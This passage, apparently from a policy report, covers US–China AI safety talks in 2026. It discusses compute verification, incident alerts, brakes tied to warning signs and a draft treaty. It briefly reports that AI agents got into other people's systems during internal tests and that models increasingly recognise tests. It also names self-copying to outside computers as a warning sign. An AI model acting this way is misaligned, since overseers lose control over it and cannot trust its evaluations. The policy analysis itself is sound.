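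There is no public evidence that the round took place. On 24 November Abiri, the law professor who argues against deregulating to win the AI race, wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that it was still due that month. By 5 December neither government had announced a date, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have met privately, but if they settled the threshold for alerts, they would still have to tell the companies that must report.

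Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the other leaders at the meeting that the United States opposed strong regulation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent later announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military decision. That would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions only safety risks and human control in general, which makes it hard to hold China to the broader commitment. The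 two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How inspectors could check a binding limit

Unlike a dialogue, a limit on building AI would need verification. Computing hardware is the easiest thing to count, because frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips and only a few companies can make the best ones. Each state could register its chips by serial number, and inspectors could check a random sample. If a state had moved 1% of its registered chips to a secret site and inspectors asked to see 300, the chance that all 300 would be in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they would catch the diversion about 95% of the time.

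A register misses chips that were never entered in it, such as the large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips already smuggled into China and the chips that Chinese factories make. American export controls may have made this harder to fix. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Foreign sales records do not include chips made in China, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories.

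The location of chips doesn't show how they are being used. Enforcing a limit on training would require counting operations, which depend on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A chip of the Nvidia H100 class can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. Satellite images can show a site of that size, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

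In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect hidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the chip's owner would keep a log of every large training run. Inspectors would later pick some chips and ask which run each fingerprint came from. They could then rerun a small part of that training to check the result. Fingerprints from a large hidden run would match nothing in the logs. The method would need tamper-resistant chips and a trusted place to rerun the training, and no two rival states have yet tried it.

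Better algorithms are a deeper problem, because they let a developer do more with the same number of operations. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a cap of C operations allows, after t years, a model that would once have needed C × rᵗ. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁵ would after three years allow what 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations achieve today. At sixfold a year, the figure would be about 2.2 × 10²⁷. The parties could lower the cap on a schedule, but they would have to guess the rate in advance. They could also try to restrict research on algorithms, but such research is hard to monitor because it needs no distinctive building that could be photographed, and one person can memorize a discovery and take it elsewhere. Developers can also get more from less computing by training on a stronger model's output,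 as the Americans accuse the Chinese companies of doing.

Inspectors inside data centres could catch some of what chip counts miss, such as an operator who splits a training run across several sites. But they cannot visit sites they don't know about, and both governments, like Khrushchev's, have things to hide from inspectors. The American military, for example, would be unlikely to welcome Chinese engineers on its classified networks.

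Shared tests before release would not require anybody to enter a data centre. American testers can already examine China's open-weight models, but Chinese testers have no similar access to closed American models. Testing at release would also miss what a company does with a model before then, and OpenAI's and Google's agents got into other people's systems during internal tests. The testers would have to show each other what they test for, and the American government classifies its test of hacking ability. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which would make the results less reliable even if both sides were honest.

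### Alerts, brakes and the fear of containment

People who want an agreement disagree about how much to ask for. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would limit the first step to incident alerts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. An alert system also doesn't restrict either side's AI programme, so neither has to worry about losing its position in the race.

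Critics doubt that anyone would use the channel. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon after the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon. Even Australia, an ally, waited about three months to hear of OpenAI's breach. The American government might also not know of an incident, because American developers report to it voluntarily. The Chinese government is more likely to know, because it requires reporting, but it is also better able to keep the report quiet.

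Abiri objects that an alert comes after something has gone wrong, and argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Wagman proposes a stronger measure, in which both countries agree in advance on warning signs linked to brakes that either can enforce without trusting the other. For example, the governments might agree that a company must halt training if one of its models can copy itself to outside computers. Trust would be unnecessary if the rival could see for itself that the data centre had stopped training, or could respond in kind if it had not. The weak point of any such plan is the warning sign, because it would usually come from a company's own tests, and a company that is ahead in the race has an incentive to read an unclear result as harmless. Leading American developers have already loosened their own promises to pause.

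Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that safety talks are a way to contain China. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A cap on training would preserve the American lead unless it let China catch up to the same ceiling. American statements and policy give the suspicion some basis. Former officials defended the talks to Chow partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. American concern about safety may still be sincere, since a government can fear both an accident and a rival. But China is unlikely to accept a proposal that it could read as a freeze unless it gets something in return, such as chips.

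Others think no deal can hold because software is too easy to hide and the prize is too large. They see AI as similar to the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons program. The comparison works for algorithms but is poor for the largest training runs, which need buildings, power lines and chips on a scale that a vaccine factory does not. A deal's value also depends on its purpose. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects an alert channel to do little to reduce competition but thinks it could still build confidence.

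### The September agreement and a binding treaty compared

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require groups of more than 16 H100-class chips to be kept at monitored sites. By the arithmetic above, 290 chips could reach the banned level in 100 days, while 16 would need about five years. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. The table compares the draft and the September agreement with the features that helped earlier treaties hold.

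| | September 2026 agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that leaders fear for themselves** | Yes, though neither has said how likely they think it is | Yes, but they would have to think it likely and close |
| **Violations visible from outside** | No, since silence looks the same as having no incidents | Large sites yes, small clusters and algorithms mostly no |
| **Cost of staying out** | None | Loss of access to AI chips |
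| **What each side gives up** | Almost nothing | The race itself |

The September agreement will probably survive because it requires so little. A precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about accidents that risked a nuclear explosion. It limited no weapons, and it outlasted the Cold War. The usefulness of the AI channel depends on details that are still missing, and the channel could even mislead if one side took silence to mean that nothing had happened.

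The draft treaty handles penalties better than the 1963 test ban did, but it would require both governments to give up a strategic programme they want, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1972. It would also require the most intrusive inspections ever agreed between rivals. Neither government is close to accepting this. A major accident might change their minds, as Chernobyl did on nuclear notification, but a convention on reporting accidents requires governments to give up far less than a ban does. A limit on only the largest training runs, with a ceiling that China could also reach, would be easier to check and easier for China to accept. It would gain less time, because algorithms would keep improving within the limit.

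### Chinese secrecy and American elections

Chinese negotiators have good reason to wonder whether an American promise will last. In 2018 Trump left the Obama administration's 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and the talks begun in Geneva lapsed. Policy can also swing within one presidency, as it did between Trump's remarks of September and November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the current goodwill. A new president will take office in January 2029, while Xi faces no term limit.

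A democracy usually breaks its promises in public. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it gave Russia six months' notice, as the treaty required. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, the rival could spend those months preparing to restart its own programme. A state that trains a forbidden model in secret gives no notice, and gains a year's lead if nobody finds out for a year. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for about two decades. Secrecy is therefore a greater threat to a binding limit on AI than open withdrawal, and it is more worrying in China because Chinese society is closed. The problem also exists on the American side, where laboratories keep their strongest models unreleased and Chinese officials cannot see them.

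The September agreement is more likely to be abandoned than cheated on, because it sets no limits and either government can end the dialogue by not scheduling the next meeting. The surest way to protect a commitment from a change of president is to put it into law. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, and no later administration has left it. An AI treaty would need 67 senators, and that much support is currently unattainable. A federal law requiring developers to report serious incidents would need fewer votes, and it would give the American staff of the channel information to send.
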